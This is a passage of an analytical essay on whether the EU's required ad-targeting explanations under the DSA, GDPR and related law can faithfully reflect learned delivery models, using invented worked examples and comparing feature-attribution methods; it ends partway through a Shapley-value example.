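# Can legally required explanations of ad-targeting models be faithful?

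## How a model chooses who sees an ad, and what a faithful explanation would be

When an advertiser buys an ad on an online platform such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or LinkedIn, the advertiser and the platform both help select who sees it. The advertiser sets *targeting criteria*, which are conditions on who may see the ad, such as an age range, a country, an interest or a list of existing customers. The platform then uses learned models and an auction to choose who sees the ad among the people who meet those conditions. This step is called *delivery*.

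Users of the larger platforms can open a short text beside an ad, headed "Why am I seeing this ad?" (the ad notice). Facebook introduced these notices in 2014, and Google and X (formerly Twitter) followed (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, *A Year Under the DSA*, 2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation of online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024 and requires platforms to tell each user the "main parameters" behind the choice of who sees an ad. Learned models now make most of that choice, using many signals at once, so people dispute whether a few lines of text can state the main parameters truthfully.

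### From the advertiser's criteria to the ad on the screen

*Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), a study of political advertising on Facebook, divides the process into ad creation and ad delivery. In ad creation, the advertiser supplies the pictures, text and link, defines the target audience, picks an objective such as clicks or sales, and sets a budget. Many of the targeting criteria are guesses about people. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook's software used raw records, such as liked pages and visited websites, to infer attributes such as "new mover" or "motherhood". Advertisers could choose from these attributes, which at the time numbered 1,420 across ten countries. They could also upload email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matched to accounts to create a "custom audience".

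Delivery starts when an ad slot opens on someone's screen. The platform can't run its best model on every ad competing for the slot, so it works in stages, starting with retrieval, which narrows the candidates. Meta (2024), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes a retrieval system called Andromeda that cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, removing more than 99.9 per cent of them before the larger ranking models run. LinkedIn's pipeline also works in stages. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) explains that there is too much traffic and there are too many campaigns to score every campaign with a deep neural network.

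For each surviving ad, a ranking model outputs a predicted response, the probability that this user will click, buy, or do whatever else the advertiser chose as the objective. The prediction goes into an auction. Facebook's own account, which *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) quotes, is that the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, give the formula:

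$$\text{total value} = \text{advertiser bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted response. Ad quality draws on feedback about the ad, including how often people hide it, and on signs of low-quality content, according to *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of how to measure the effects of advertising. On Facebook, the advertiser usually states a budget and a bidding strategy, and an algorithm works out what to bid in each auction, as Nagaraj Rao and Korolova point out. All three terms are therefore outputs of machine learning. LinkedIn's simpler score multiplies the bid per click by the predicted click rate and by 1,000, which gives the income the platform can expect from a thousand showings.

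In an invented example, a running-shoe shop bids €1 per click and an insurer bids €3 on a platform that uses LinkedIn's formula. For one user, the model predicts a click rate of 2 per cent for the shoe ad and 0.5 per cent for the insurance ad. The shop scores 20 and the insurer 15, so the user sees the shoe ad. For a neighbour of the same age, the model predicts 1 per cent for the shoe ad and 0.5 per cent for the insurance ad. The scores are 10 and 15, so the neighbour sees the insurance ad. Both people met both advertisers' criteria and neither bid changed, so the different result comes entirely from the predicted click rate for the shoe ad.

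### How much the advertiser still decides

Meta now offers advertisers fewer targeting attributes than it did when Andreou and colleagues catalogued them. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, trace the change to several pressures on the company. Apple's privacy rules for phone apps reduced the user data Meta received, especially from advertisers. Legal settlements over discrimination in job and housing ads, and public criticism of political advertising, pushed Meta to withdraw thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. Meta instead offered tools, branded Advantage+, that find an audience for the advertiser.

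Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, a developer guide last updated in June 2026, describes an option that widens the pool of people the delivery system can search. Location, minimum age, language and lists of people to exclude remain firm limits, but the guide does not include interests, gender or maximum age among them. With the option on, the advertiser can set the minimum age only between 18 and 25, and the maximum stays at 65, so an ad with a preferred age range of 25 to 35 can still reach a 50-year-old. The option is on by default for new campaigns with default criteria, and for criteria the advertiser has marked as relaxed. Meta's *Advantage custom audience*, a companion page, describes a similar option for uploaded customer lists, also on by default for the objectives that support it. These defaults do not show how many advertisers leave the options on.

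The models that take over the choice have grown at the same time. Their inputs used to have names, at least inside the company. In a post on sequence learning, Meta (2024) says its earlier ad models used thousands of signals that engineers designed by hand. The newer models learn directly from the sequence of a person's actions. Meta (2025) introduced the largest of them, GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), which learns from clicks, views and other interactions with both ads and ordinary posts, as well as from attributes such as age, location and ad format. One person's sequence could then run to thousands of events. By August 2026, Meta (2026) was training GEM on histories of up to tens of thousands of tokens, the units into which software divides a history. The model had billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in its main network and trillions more in its lookup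 tables.

GEM influences which ads users see mostly through other models. Meta uses it to teach hundreds of smaller models, each for a particular surface or purpose, partly by training them to imitate GEM's outputs. Meta also retrains its foundation models continuously. In late 2025, it launched a ranking system on Instagram that has on the order of a trillion parameters and returns results in about a tenth of a second (Meta, 2026). The system sends requests to different models depending on the user's context and intent. Meta credits it with a 3 per cent rise in ad conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) among affected users, so the company has a commercial reason to keep developing such systems whatever regulators and Apple do.

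A notice can't summarise the workings of a single model, because a retrieval model, a ranking model, a quality model and a bidding algorithm all contribute. The ranking model's parameters may also change within days. The models contain nothing labelled "interest in running". Their lookup tables assign a row of numbers to each identifier, such as a particular page or ad. Several kinds of input can share one table, and if the table is too small, unrelated identifiers share a row. A person or another program has to translate the numbers into a phrase like "interested in running" afterwards.

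Benzaamia and colleagues call the result a structural shift from targeting by advertisers to targeting by algorithm. The shift is incomplete, because advertisers can still switch the automation off, and they keep a good deal of influence that even a full list of their targeting criteria would not show. For example, they choose the picture in the ad, which is one of the model's inputs. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova argue that a job advertiser who uses only pictures of men is doing something almost equivalent to targeting men, since experiments have found that changing the people in the picture changes who is shown the ad.

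### Faithful and plausible

Research on explaining learned models distinguishes between *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, and *faithful* ones, which identify what actually drove the decision. The usual source for this distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper on language-processing software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process.

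An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. A keen runner who reads "you are seeing this ad because you are interested in running" will probably believe it, even if the model's high prediction came from the runner's habit of watching videos late at night. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst kind when explanations carry legal weight. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes what the forecast was actually based on. An absurd explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

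Asking users whether a notice seems right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model they do not understand, and if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation is useful does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

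Testing faithfulness against the model itself is also hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, reports that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next. Testing is harder still for ad models because outsiders do not have the model.

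Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the process it describes loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and which inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This seems the right standard for ad notices too, since no one expects a three-line notice to reproduce a model with a trillion parameters. Applying it requires distinguishing two ways of falling short that matter here. An *omission* is a factor that mattered to the decision but is missing from the explanation. A *false mention* is a factor that the explanation lists although it played no part. A short text has to omit something, and how serious an omission is depends on how much the missing factor mattered. A platform can avoid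 false mentions, at least in principle, because it can always leave a factor out.

Andreou and colleagues used a closely related pair of tests, completeness and correctness, to compare Facebook's notices with the criteria they had set as advertisers. A notice could pass both tests and still contain nothing about delivery. The researchers knew this and set delivery aside because its outcome depends on every competing advertiser and every available user, as well as on Facebook's matching algorithm.

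### What the explanation could be true of

Much of the confusion about ad notices comes from not specifying what they describe. A notice could describe the advertiser's criteria, which the platform stores in its database. Anyone with access to that record can check the notice against it in seconds, without needing a theory of explanation.

A notice could instead describe the model's computation by listing which inputs raised or lowered the predicted response for this user and this ad. The evidence for such a description is the behaviour of a very large network. Any list of main factors also assumes that some inputs matter more than others and that each input's contribution is independent of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, say it has been justifiably criticised, and decline to endorse it. Meta says GEM learns which *combinations* of features matter, which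 is a reason for caution about the assumption.

Or the notice could describe what caused this person to see this ad, that is, what would have had to be different for them to see something else. This cause includes more than the model. In the invented auction above, the first user saw shoes because the shop scored 20 against the insurer's 15. Had the insurer bid €4.50 instead of €3, it would have scored 22.5 and won, without any change in the user, the shop's criteria or the model's predictions. The insurer's low bid is therefore among the causes, and so is its remaining budget, if the bidding algorithm takes that into account. Few users would want to read about the insurer's budget. They presumably want to know the part of the cause that concerns them, which is why they saw the ad and not one of the many others who were equally eligible.

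The same sentence can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Suppose an advertiser enters a preferred age range of 25 to 35, and a 50-year-old sees the ad. "The advertiser wanted to reach people aged 25 to 35" accurately reports the criteria, but it is a false mention when given as a reason why the 50-year-old saw the ad.

Meta's own notices mix these senses. Castleman and Korolova describe two sections: "Advertiser Choices", which reports the advertiser's criteria, and "Your activity", added in 2023, which lists things the user did that influenced delivery. Meta produces the activity section with machine-learning models similar to those that inform delivery. Because one set of models is used to describe another, the faithfulness of that section needs to be tested separately.

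### An invented campaign in numbers

A true statement of the criteria for an ad can convey very little. In an invented example, a platform has 70 million users, and the running-shoe shop sets the criteria "adult, in Germany", which 60 million of them meet. By the end of the campaign, 60,000 people have seen the ad.

A convenient unit for the narrowing is the bit. One bit is one halving of the group, so going from N people to n people takes log₂(N/n) bits. Halving 70 million ten times leaves about 68,000, so the step from all users to the 60,000 viewers takes slightly more than ten bits. It splits into a part for the criteria and a part for delivery:

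$$\log_2\frac{70{,}000{,}000}{60{,}000} = \log_2\frac{70{,}000{,}000}{60{,}000{,}000} + \log_2\frac{60{,}000{,}000}{60{,}000} \approx 0.2 + 10.0 = 10.2$$

The advertiser's criteria accounted for about 2 per cent of the selection. A notice that reads "the advertiser wanted to reach adults in Germany" is true, but it is equally true of the 59.94 million eligible people who did not see the ad, so it explains almost nothing about why the platform showed it to those who did.

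The result depends on how broad the criteria are, as two variations on the campaign show. In each, 60,000 people again see the ad.

| Criteria (invented) | Eligible users | Bits from criteria | Bits from delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, in Germany | 60 million | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Adult, in Munich | 1.2 million | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| On the shop's customer list | 120,000 | 9.2 | 1.0 |

For the customer list, a notice that gives only the advertiser's criteria would be a good explanation if the platform really had to keep to the list. Default settings that relax the advertiser's criteria move campaigns towards the top row, where such a notice is least useful.

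The model accounts for only part of the ten bits of delivery. If 20 million of the eligible people never opened the app during the campaign, their absence accounts for 0.6 of a bit. The budget largely determined that there were 60,000 viewers rather than 600,000, while the predictions and the auction determined which people they were. The split also attributes every exclusion to the criteria, even when the model would have been unlikely to pick the people excluded. If the model could have chosen from all 70 million users, it might hardly ever have picked anyone outside Germany for a German shop, and the country criterion would then have changed even less than 0.2 bits suggests.

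A short notice can still be informative. Suppose that 1.5 million of the eligible people had recently visited a website about running, and that 30,000 of the 60,000 viewers came from this group. A visitor to the website then had a 2 per cent chance of seeing the ad, twenty times the 0.1 per cent chance for eligible people in general. For those 30,000 viewers, an extra line about the website would convey 4.3 bits, about twenty times as much as the line about adults in Germany. But the line could be unfaithful, because bits measure only association. If the model had relied on purchase records that most of these visitors happened to share, and had not used the website visits, the line would be a false mention.

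## What the legal texts demand of a "main parameters" statement

Suppose the running-shoe shop's notice mentions visits to the running website, although the model relied on purchase records. Whether the platform has broken EU law depends on the wording of a few provisions. The DSA's provisions on the subject never use the word "faithful", and only one mentions accuracy. Lawyers have to infer from phrases such as "main parameters" and "meaningful information" how truthful the law requires the notice to be.

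### Three duties in the Digital Services Act

The DSA text published by the Council of the EU (2022) contains three duties to state main parameters. Articles 26 and 27 apply to online platforms in general, apart from small firms. Article 39, on ad repositories, applies only to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Provision | Where the statement appears | What the platform must state | Wording on accuracy |
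|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(1)(d) | Directly accessible from each ad, in real time | Main parameters that determined who sees the ad and, where applicable, how to change them | None |
| Article 27 | Terms and conditions | Most significant criteria for what the system suggests, and reasons for their relative importance | None |
| Article 39(2)(e) | Public, searchable repository | Main parameters for aiming the ad at particular groups or excluding them | "Reasonable efforts" to ensure accuracy and completeness |

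Article 26, which governs the ad notice, requires the platform to ensure that each user can find "meaningful information" on the main parameters "used to determine" who receives the ad. On a literal reading of "used", listing a factor that the system ignored breaches the article, even without a separate rule on accuracy. The duty to "ensure" is also stricter than the "reasonable efforts" that suffice for the repository.

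On the same literal reading, the article covers delivery as well as the advertiser's targeting criteria, because both determine the recipient. In the hypothetical German campaign, a notice that gave only the criteria "adult, in Germany" would omit nearly everything that determined who saw the ad.

The DSA's recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain the purpose of the rules. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. According to recital 68, users should receive "meaningful explanations of the logic used". These should cover the method, for example whether the advertising is contextual (matched to the page, not the person), and "where applicable, the main profiling criteria used". Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests.

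Under Article 26, the platform has to explain how its system chose the recipient for an ad, while recital 68 describes an explanation of how the system chose the ad for the recipient. The insurer's bid in the invented auction belongs only in the second explanation. Since only the article is binding, a platform can probably leave the bid out.

Article 27 covers recommender systems, the software that selects and orders posts, videos or products. It is the only one of the three provisions that specifies what main parameters must include, namely the criteria "most significant in determining the information suggested" and the reasons for their relative importance. The platform writes this statement once for all its users, so the DSA sets out the required content more fully for a general document than for the notice about one person and one ad. A court could apply the definition to Article 26 as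 well, because the same phrase in neighbouring articles normally has the same meaning. A platform could reply that the drafters left it out of Article 26 on purpose.

The requirement to give reasons for relative importance fits a system whose engineers set the weights by hand. In a learned model, training sets the weights, so the true reason someone's viewing history counts for more than their age may be only that this weighting improved the predictions. A platform can still explain choices that people made, such as training the model to predict purchases instead of clicks, but those choices do not explain why one input outweighs another.

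The repository rule in Article 39 is weaker than Article 26. A platform must state whether the ad "was intended to be presented specifically to one or more particular groups", and if so, the main parameters "used for that purpose". The advertiser's criteria describe an intention, so an entry that lists only those criteria can be accurate and complete under the article. Recital 95 calls for "both information about targeting criteria and delivery criteria", but the article itself does not mention delivery criteria. A researcher could argue that a platform also intends an ad for a group when its models direct the ad to that group, but "intended" is an awkward word for the output of a learned model. Publishing only the advertiser's criteria is therefore defensible under Article 39 but much harder to defend under Article 26.

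### The origin of the phrase

The phrase "main parameters" entered EU platform law through the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, which protects the hotels, shops and app developers that depend on marketplaces and search engines to reach customers. Article 5 requires marketplaces to set out the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines must set out the parameters that "individually or collectively are most significant". Recital 24 describes the main parameters as a limited set drawn from a possibly much larger number.

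Legislators originally used the phrase "main parameters" in rules meant to help businesses improve their ranking. A hotel that learns that fast replies improve its position, for example, can reply faster. In 2019, the EU amended its main consumer-protection directive to give shoppers similar information about search results. The drafters of the DSA then applied the phrase to ad notices, although the people who open those notices have no ranking to improve.

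The DSA leaves out the words "individually or collectively", which matter for models with many inputs. Suppose one prediction could be divided into shares, with 12 per cent for the user's location, 8 per cent for age and 0.04 per cent for each of 2,000 recorded actions. Location and age are the most significant parameters individually, but a notice that named only those two would omit the recorded actions, which collectively account for 80 per cent. This pattern is quite likely in models such as Meta's GEM, which learn from thousands of events per person. Under the DSA's wording, a platform could defend listing either location and age or the recorded actions as the main parameters.

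The 2019 Regulation is also more explicit about truth than the DSA. Under recital 27, the description must rest on "actual data on the relevance of the ranking parameters used", and commercial interests can never justify refusing to name the main parameters. But under Article 5(6), platforms need not disclose their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, allow someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

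### How the Commission tells firms to choose

The most detailed official advice on choosing main parameters is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2020). The guidelines are not binding and apply to rankings of goods, services and websites. They cover advertising only where it affects the relative prominence of those offers, so they do not govern ad notices as such, but they show what the Commission had in mind when it used the phrase "main parameters".

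The Commission suggests several ways to find the main parameters:

- A firm can start from what drove the design of its algorithm, such as a wish to show local, cheap or high-quality goods.
- It can consider what it regards as a top result, or what would satisfy its customers most.
- If there are many parameters, it can sort them into broad categories and work backwards, removing those with only a peripheral role.
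- It should look for unexpected factors, including ones that business users would assume to be irrelevant.
- It can consider which facts would be most useful for business users to know.

Most of this advice concerns intentions and readers, and a firm could follow much of it without measuring anything. Paragraph 47, however, sets a factual standard. The stated parameters must be "a true reflection of what determines ranking", whether or not a business can influence them, and a firm cannot simply refer to "algorithms that use artificial intelligence". Describing the designers' intentions meets this standard when engineers write those intentions into the ranking rules, but it may not when a model learns the rules. For example, a marketplace may build a system to promote quality and end up with one that mostly rewards low prices, because low prices predicted the clicks it trained on. A statement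 based on what the designers wanted would then be false, even if they sincerely believed it.

The Commission considered large models, giving the example of a marketplace that assigns up to 10,000 features to each consumer. It does not expect the marketplace to list these features, but the firm may need to describe how its ranking behaves. For example, it may need to say that results vary greatly between consumers, that privacy settings weaken personalisation, and that paid placement counts for more when personalisation works badly. The firm can check these statements about the whole system against its own records, and they could be true even if nobody could explain any individual ranking.

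When a firm uses machine learning, the Commission suggests explaining how much it affects ranking (its "amplitude") and how often it may change the main parameters. If it does change them, the firm must update its description. For randomised results, the Commission suggests a factual indication of how large the effect could be. The firm can keep exact weights secret, but it must add at least a "second layer" to its list of factors, explaining why they matter. The Commission also warns that too much information can leave readers with no meaningful information.

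### The Court's standard for automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also uses the phrase "meaningful information". Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted this phrase, and the leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

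A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the firm invoked trade secrecy. It had told CK that certain social and demographic data were weighted equally in her score. The information it gave her, including the score, indicated very good credit standing, although it had actually profiled her as unable to afford the contract.

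The Vienna court that referred the case recognized that if CK could not check the explanation, any firm could supply a false one and her right would be worthless. The court's expert proposed that she receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. So that she could verify these, the firm would also give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

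The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using someone's data to reach a specific result. The words "actually applied" come close to a legal definition of faithfulness. Neither an account of how such systems usually work nor a plausible story about CK's finances would meet this standard. But the court also held that a firm cannot comply merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

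The CJEU reached this result partly by comparing translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR stress that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it must be important. The English and German words can mean both that people can understand the information and that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so a firm has to satisfy all of them. It also relied on the purpose of the right, since people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

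The judgment suggests that, for profiling, a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. CK, for example, might learn that the score would have passed at a different address. Such a statement is short, and anyone with access to the scoring system can test it by changing the address and rerunning the calculation.

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) emphasises that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The CJEU rejected a national rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake. A firm that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Trade secrecy can therefore limit what the person sees, but it does not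 prevent the authority or court from checking whether the explanation is true.

### Whether that standard reaches ads

CK's right applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 treat typical targeted ads as not meeting this test, with exceptions that depend on the circumstances. One such exception might be repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

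The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, has since addressed platforms directly in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), adopted in final form on 17 September 2026. The guidelines leave open the possibility that a recommender system makes a "decision" in the GDPR's sense when it shows someone specific content, notably when the consequences can be serious. This passage concerns recommendations, but if choosing a post can count as a decision, it is hard to see why choosing a loan ad could not. Since the DSA leaves GDPR rights untouched, the "actually applied" standard may therefore hold alongside Article 26 for ads with serious consequences.

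The EDPB also points out that a platform must give the GDPR's general information when it obtains someone's data, whereas an ad notice may come after the platform has processed the data. The earlier information can't explain why a particular ad appeared, because nobody has chosen the ad yet. Neither the privacy policy nor the ad notice can replace the other.

### A more explicit rule for political ads

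Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, shows that legislators could write a clearer provision than Article 39 of the DSA. It defines targeting techniques and ad-delivery techniques separately, and the latter include optimisation that uses automated processing of personal data to increase an ad's circulation, reach or visibility. Under this regulation, a list of the advertiser's criteria therefore cannot serve as a description of delivery, a possibility that Article 39 leaves open.

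Article 19 requires anyone who uses targeting or ad-delivery techniques with personal data to help people understand "the logic involved and the main parameters". They must identify the groups they targeted, the categories of personal data they used, and their reasons for choosing the parameters. They must also disclose whether an AI system helped target or deliver the ad, and keep records of the techniques and parameters they used. The records matter because an inspector can later compare them with the notice to check whether it is true.

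Even here, the duty to give reasons for choosing parameters makes sense only if a person chose them. The Regulation is the most explicit of the legal texts, but it applies to few ads on Meta's and Google's platforms because both companies stopped carrying political ads in the EU before the rules took full effect in October 2025.

### Banning a practice instead of explaining it

The DSA also bans some ad targeting outright. Platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. They also may not show ads based on profiling with personal data to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. These bans benefit users whether or not they read or understand an explanation.

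The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend this approach to commercial practices. Its targets include manipulative and addictive design, unfair personalisation and practices that maximise spending. The Commission is particularly concerned about firms that use profiling to exploit consumers' vulnerabilities for profit. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new and fairly specific obligations in the proposal's chapter on digital fairness. Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal before it becomes law.

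The proposal would replace the consumer-protection directive that contains the 2019 rule on search results, but it carries over that directive's provisions on misleading actions and omissions. The duty to explain rankings to shoppers should therefore remain alongside the new restrictions. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomes the new prohibitions but objects that the package still leaves too much responsibility with users.

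Under a ban, an authority rather than the user has to find out what the model did. Suppose a betting company's ads reach many people with gambling problems. The advertiser may have set no criterion that mentions gambling, and the model may have no input labelled gambling. To prove that the system exploited a vulnerability, the authority would have to show that the system picked these people out through other signals, such as betting late at night. That requires knowing what caused the ads to be delivered, which is much like what an ad notice is supposed to explain. Unlike a user, the authority can demand internal data and examine thousands of cases together, which may reveal a clear pattern even when the reasons for one person's ad are unclear.

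### Three codes for every ad

In the open advertising market, several companies may help to choose an ad before it reaches a website or app. One may hold the data about the user, another may place the bid, and the platform that owes the user an explanation may know little about either. The trade association for digital advertising in Europe designed a standard message to pass the information along. IAB Europe's *DSA Transparency Approach Summary* (2023) reduces the main parameters to three codes:

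| Code | When a company reports it |
|---|---|
| Profiling | It used information about the person's activity, interests, demographics or other characteristics, collected across contexts |
| Basic advertising | It used the context, such as the page, device or rough location, or simple controls such as a limit on repeat showings |
| Precise geolocation | It used the person's position to within 500 metres |

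Each code is a yes or a no. Under the specification, companies are not to add anything else to the profiling field, including audience segment names. Whoever shows the notice can choose the wording, as long as it accurately reflects the code's meaning.

IAB Europe justifies this by saying that companies describe their targeting methods with thousands or even millions of terms, and that passing them all along would bring "mess and complexity". It adds that sending details about people through a chain of firms would create privacy risks, and that advertisers do not want others to learn their methods. The three codes correspond to choices in the consent pop-ups that many websites use, so a user can connect the notice to a setting. The association expected to add detail later about the kinds and sources of data, but not about the characteristics of users.

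A company can easily avoid false mentions in the codes, because it knows whether it used profiling. But the codes omit a great deal. Three yes/no answers can convey at most three bits on average, whereas delivery in the invented German campaign took ten. In practice the codes probably convey much less, because most personalised ads, including both the shoe ad and the loan ad, would carry the same answer, "profiling: yes".

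The codes show the user whether the advertising is contextual or of another type, which is recital 68's own example, but they omit the "main profiling criteria". Since the recital lists those criteria separately, reporting only that profiling was used does not seem to be enough, at least where the companies involved know the criteria. Large platforms that run their own ad systems have less excuse for the omission than a website at the end of a long chain, because they hold the data and models themselves.

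### A useful summary or a true account

These texts support two readings of "meaningful information". The notice could be a summary meant to help an ordinary user, or a brief account of how the system actually chose that user.

The words "main", "clear" and "concise" are the first argument for the summary. A platform has to produce the notice in real time for each ad and each person, and few people will read more than a few lines. The CJEU rejected exhaustive descriptions even for a credit refusal, which matters more to most people than an ad. Article 26 also links the parameters to ways of changing them, which suggests that the notice should concentrate on things a user can control, such as an interest category they can switch off, rather than a row of numbers in a lookup table.

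Platforms can add that the DSA already provides for a fuller account elsewhere. Under Article 40(3), regulators can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. Article 40 also protects trade secrets when regulators and researchers receive data, so platforms can argue that it would be odd to require a public notice to reveal information that is protected even in a confidential exchange. A truthful notice could also compromise privacy, since one about an ad for baby clothes might disclose a pregnancy to anyone who glanced at the screen.

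The case for the true account rests on the words "used to determine" in Article 26 and on the neighbouring texts. The standard is "actual data" in the 2019 Regulation, "a true reflection" in the Commission's guidelines, and the procedure "actually applied" in the CJEU's judgment. It would be strange if the same words in the DSA allowed a platform to name factors it had not used. The secrecy argument is also weaker than it looks. Article 26 contains no exception for trade secrets, and naming the few factors that mattered most for one ad reveals little about a model with a trillion parameters. A competitor that collected millions of notices might learn more, but the CJEU's solution, in which an official inspects what the firm wants to hide, would remove much of that risk.

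User control is a reason to give the accurate explanation. Suppose a notice lists an interest in running and offers a switch to turn it off. The user turns it off, but the shoe ads keep coming because the model used the user's habit of watching videos late at night to select them. The summary was easy to read, but it didn't give the user control over the ads, which was the reason for keeping it simple.

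The two readings conflict less over false mentions than over omissions. Neither gives a platform good grounds for naming a factor that played no part, and both allow it to leave some factors out, since the word "main" has no other purpose. They disagree when the most important factor is hard to put into words, such as the resemblance between one person's last 4,000 actions and those of people who bought shoes. A platform could write "your activity on Instagram", which is true and readable but applies to almost everyone. A supporter of the summary would accept that line, but a supporter of the true account would want to know which activity, and could cite recital 68's "main profiling criteria" in support.

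The words "main" and "most significant" imply a ranking of causes, but neither the DSA nor the Commission's guidelines specify how to measure it, which is a problem even for a platform determined to tell the truth. One engineer might remove each input in turn and see how far the prediction falls. Another might compare the user with an average user, or with the neighbour who saw the insurance ad. Both could analyse the same model and the same person without making a mistake and still produce different lists.

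## What mathematics shows about ranking the causes of one decision

The engineer who removes one input at a time and the engineer who compares the user with an average user are both using *feature attribution*, which gives each of a model's inputs a number for its share in one output. Their lists differ because their methods measure different things, as an example with only three inputs can show.

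### Four attribution methods

In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the list of the user's inputs and f(x) is the score. Most methods also compare x with a reference input called the *baseline*, written b. An engineer might choose a user with every input at zero, a user with average values, or a sample of real users, in which case the method averages over the sample.

*Leave-one-out* replaces one input, number j, with its baseline value and records how far the score falls:

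$$\text{LOO}_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } b_j \text{ in place of } x_j)$$

The *gradient* is the slope of the score when input j changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays the same:

$$\text{Gradient}_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

It needs no baseline, but it measures how sensitive the score is to an input, not how much of the score the input supplied.

*Shapley values* come from a 1953 method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP is the best-known version for learned models. It starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to the user's values one at a time, and notes how much the score moves when input j switches. It then averages that movement over every possible order. With p inputs in a set N, the formula is

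$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the user's values and the rest have baseline values. Three inputs give eight such sets, but the number doubles with each further input, so software for large models works with a sample of them.

*Integrated Gradients* moves all the inputs together, in a straight line, from the baseline to the user's values and adds up each input's slope along the way:

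$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the same shares when the score is a weighted sum, such as 3A + 2B, and they use the same baseline. Their shares can differ when the effect of one input depends on another.

### A shoe ad with three inputs

Suppose a platform scores the running-shoe ad with this invented formula:

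$$f = 10\cdot\max(A,B) + 2\cdot C$$

A is 1 if the user has visited the shoe shop's site, B is 1 if the user follows running accounts, and C is 1 if it is evening. Otherwise each is 0. The formula takes the larger of A and B, so a user earns ten points for either one and no more for both. All three are 1 for this user, who scores 12.

| Method and baseline | Shop visit (A) | Running accounts (B) | Evening (C) | Largest share |
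|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, all zeros | 0 | 0 | 2 | Evening |
| Shapley, all zeros | 5 | 5 | 2 | Running signals |
| Shapley, a user with only A | 0 | 0 | 2 | Evening |
| Shapley, a user with only C | 5 | 5 | 0 | Running signals |

If the engineer removes either the shop visit or the running accounts, the other still adds the ten points. Only removing the evening lowers the score, so leave-one-out makes the time of day the main parameter. An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the inputs can be added, and three inputs have six orders. The shop visit comes before the running accounts in three of them and adds ten points each time. In the other three it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 5.

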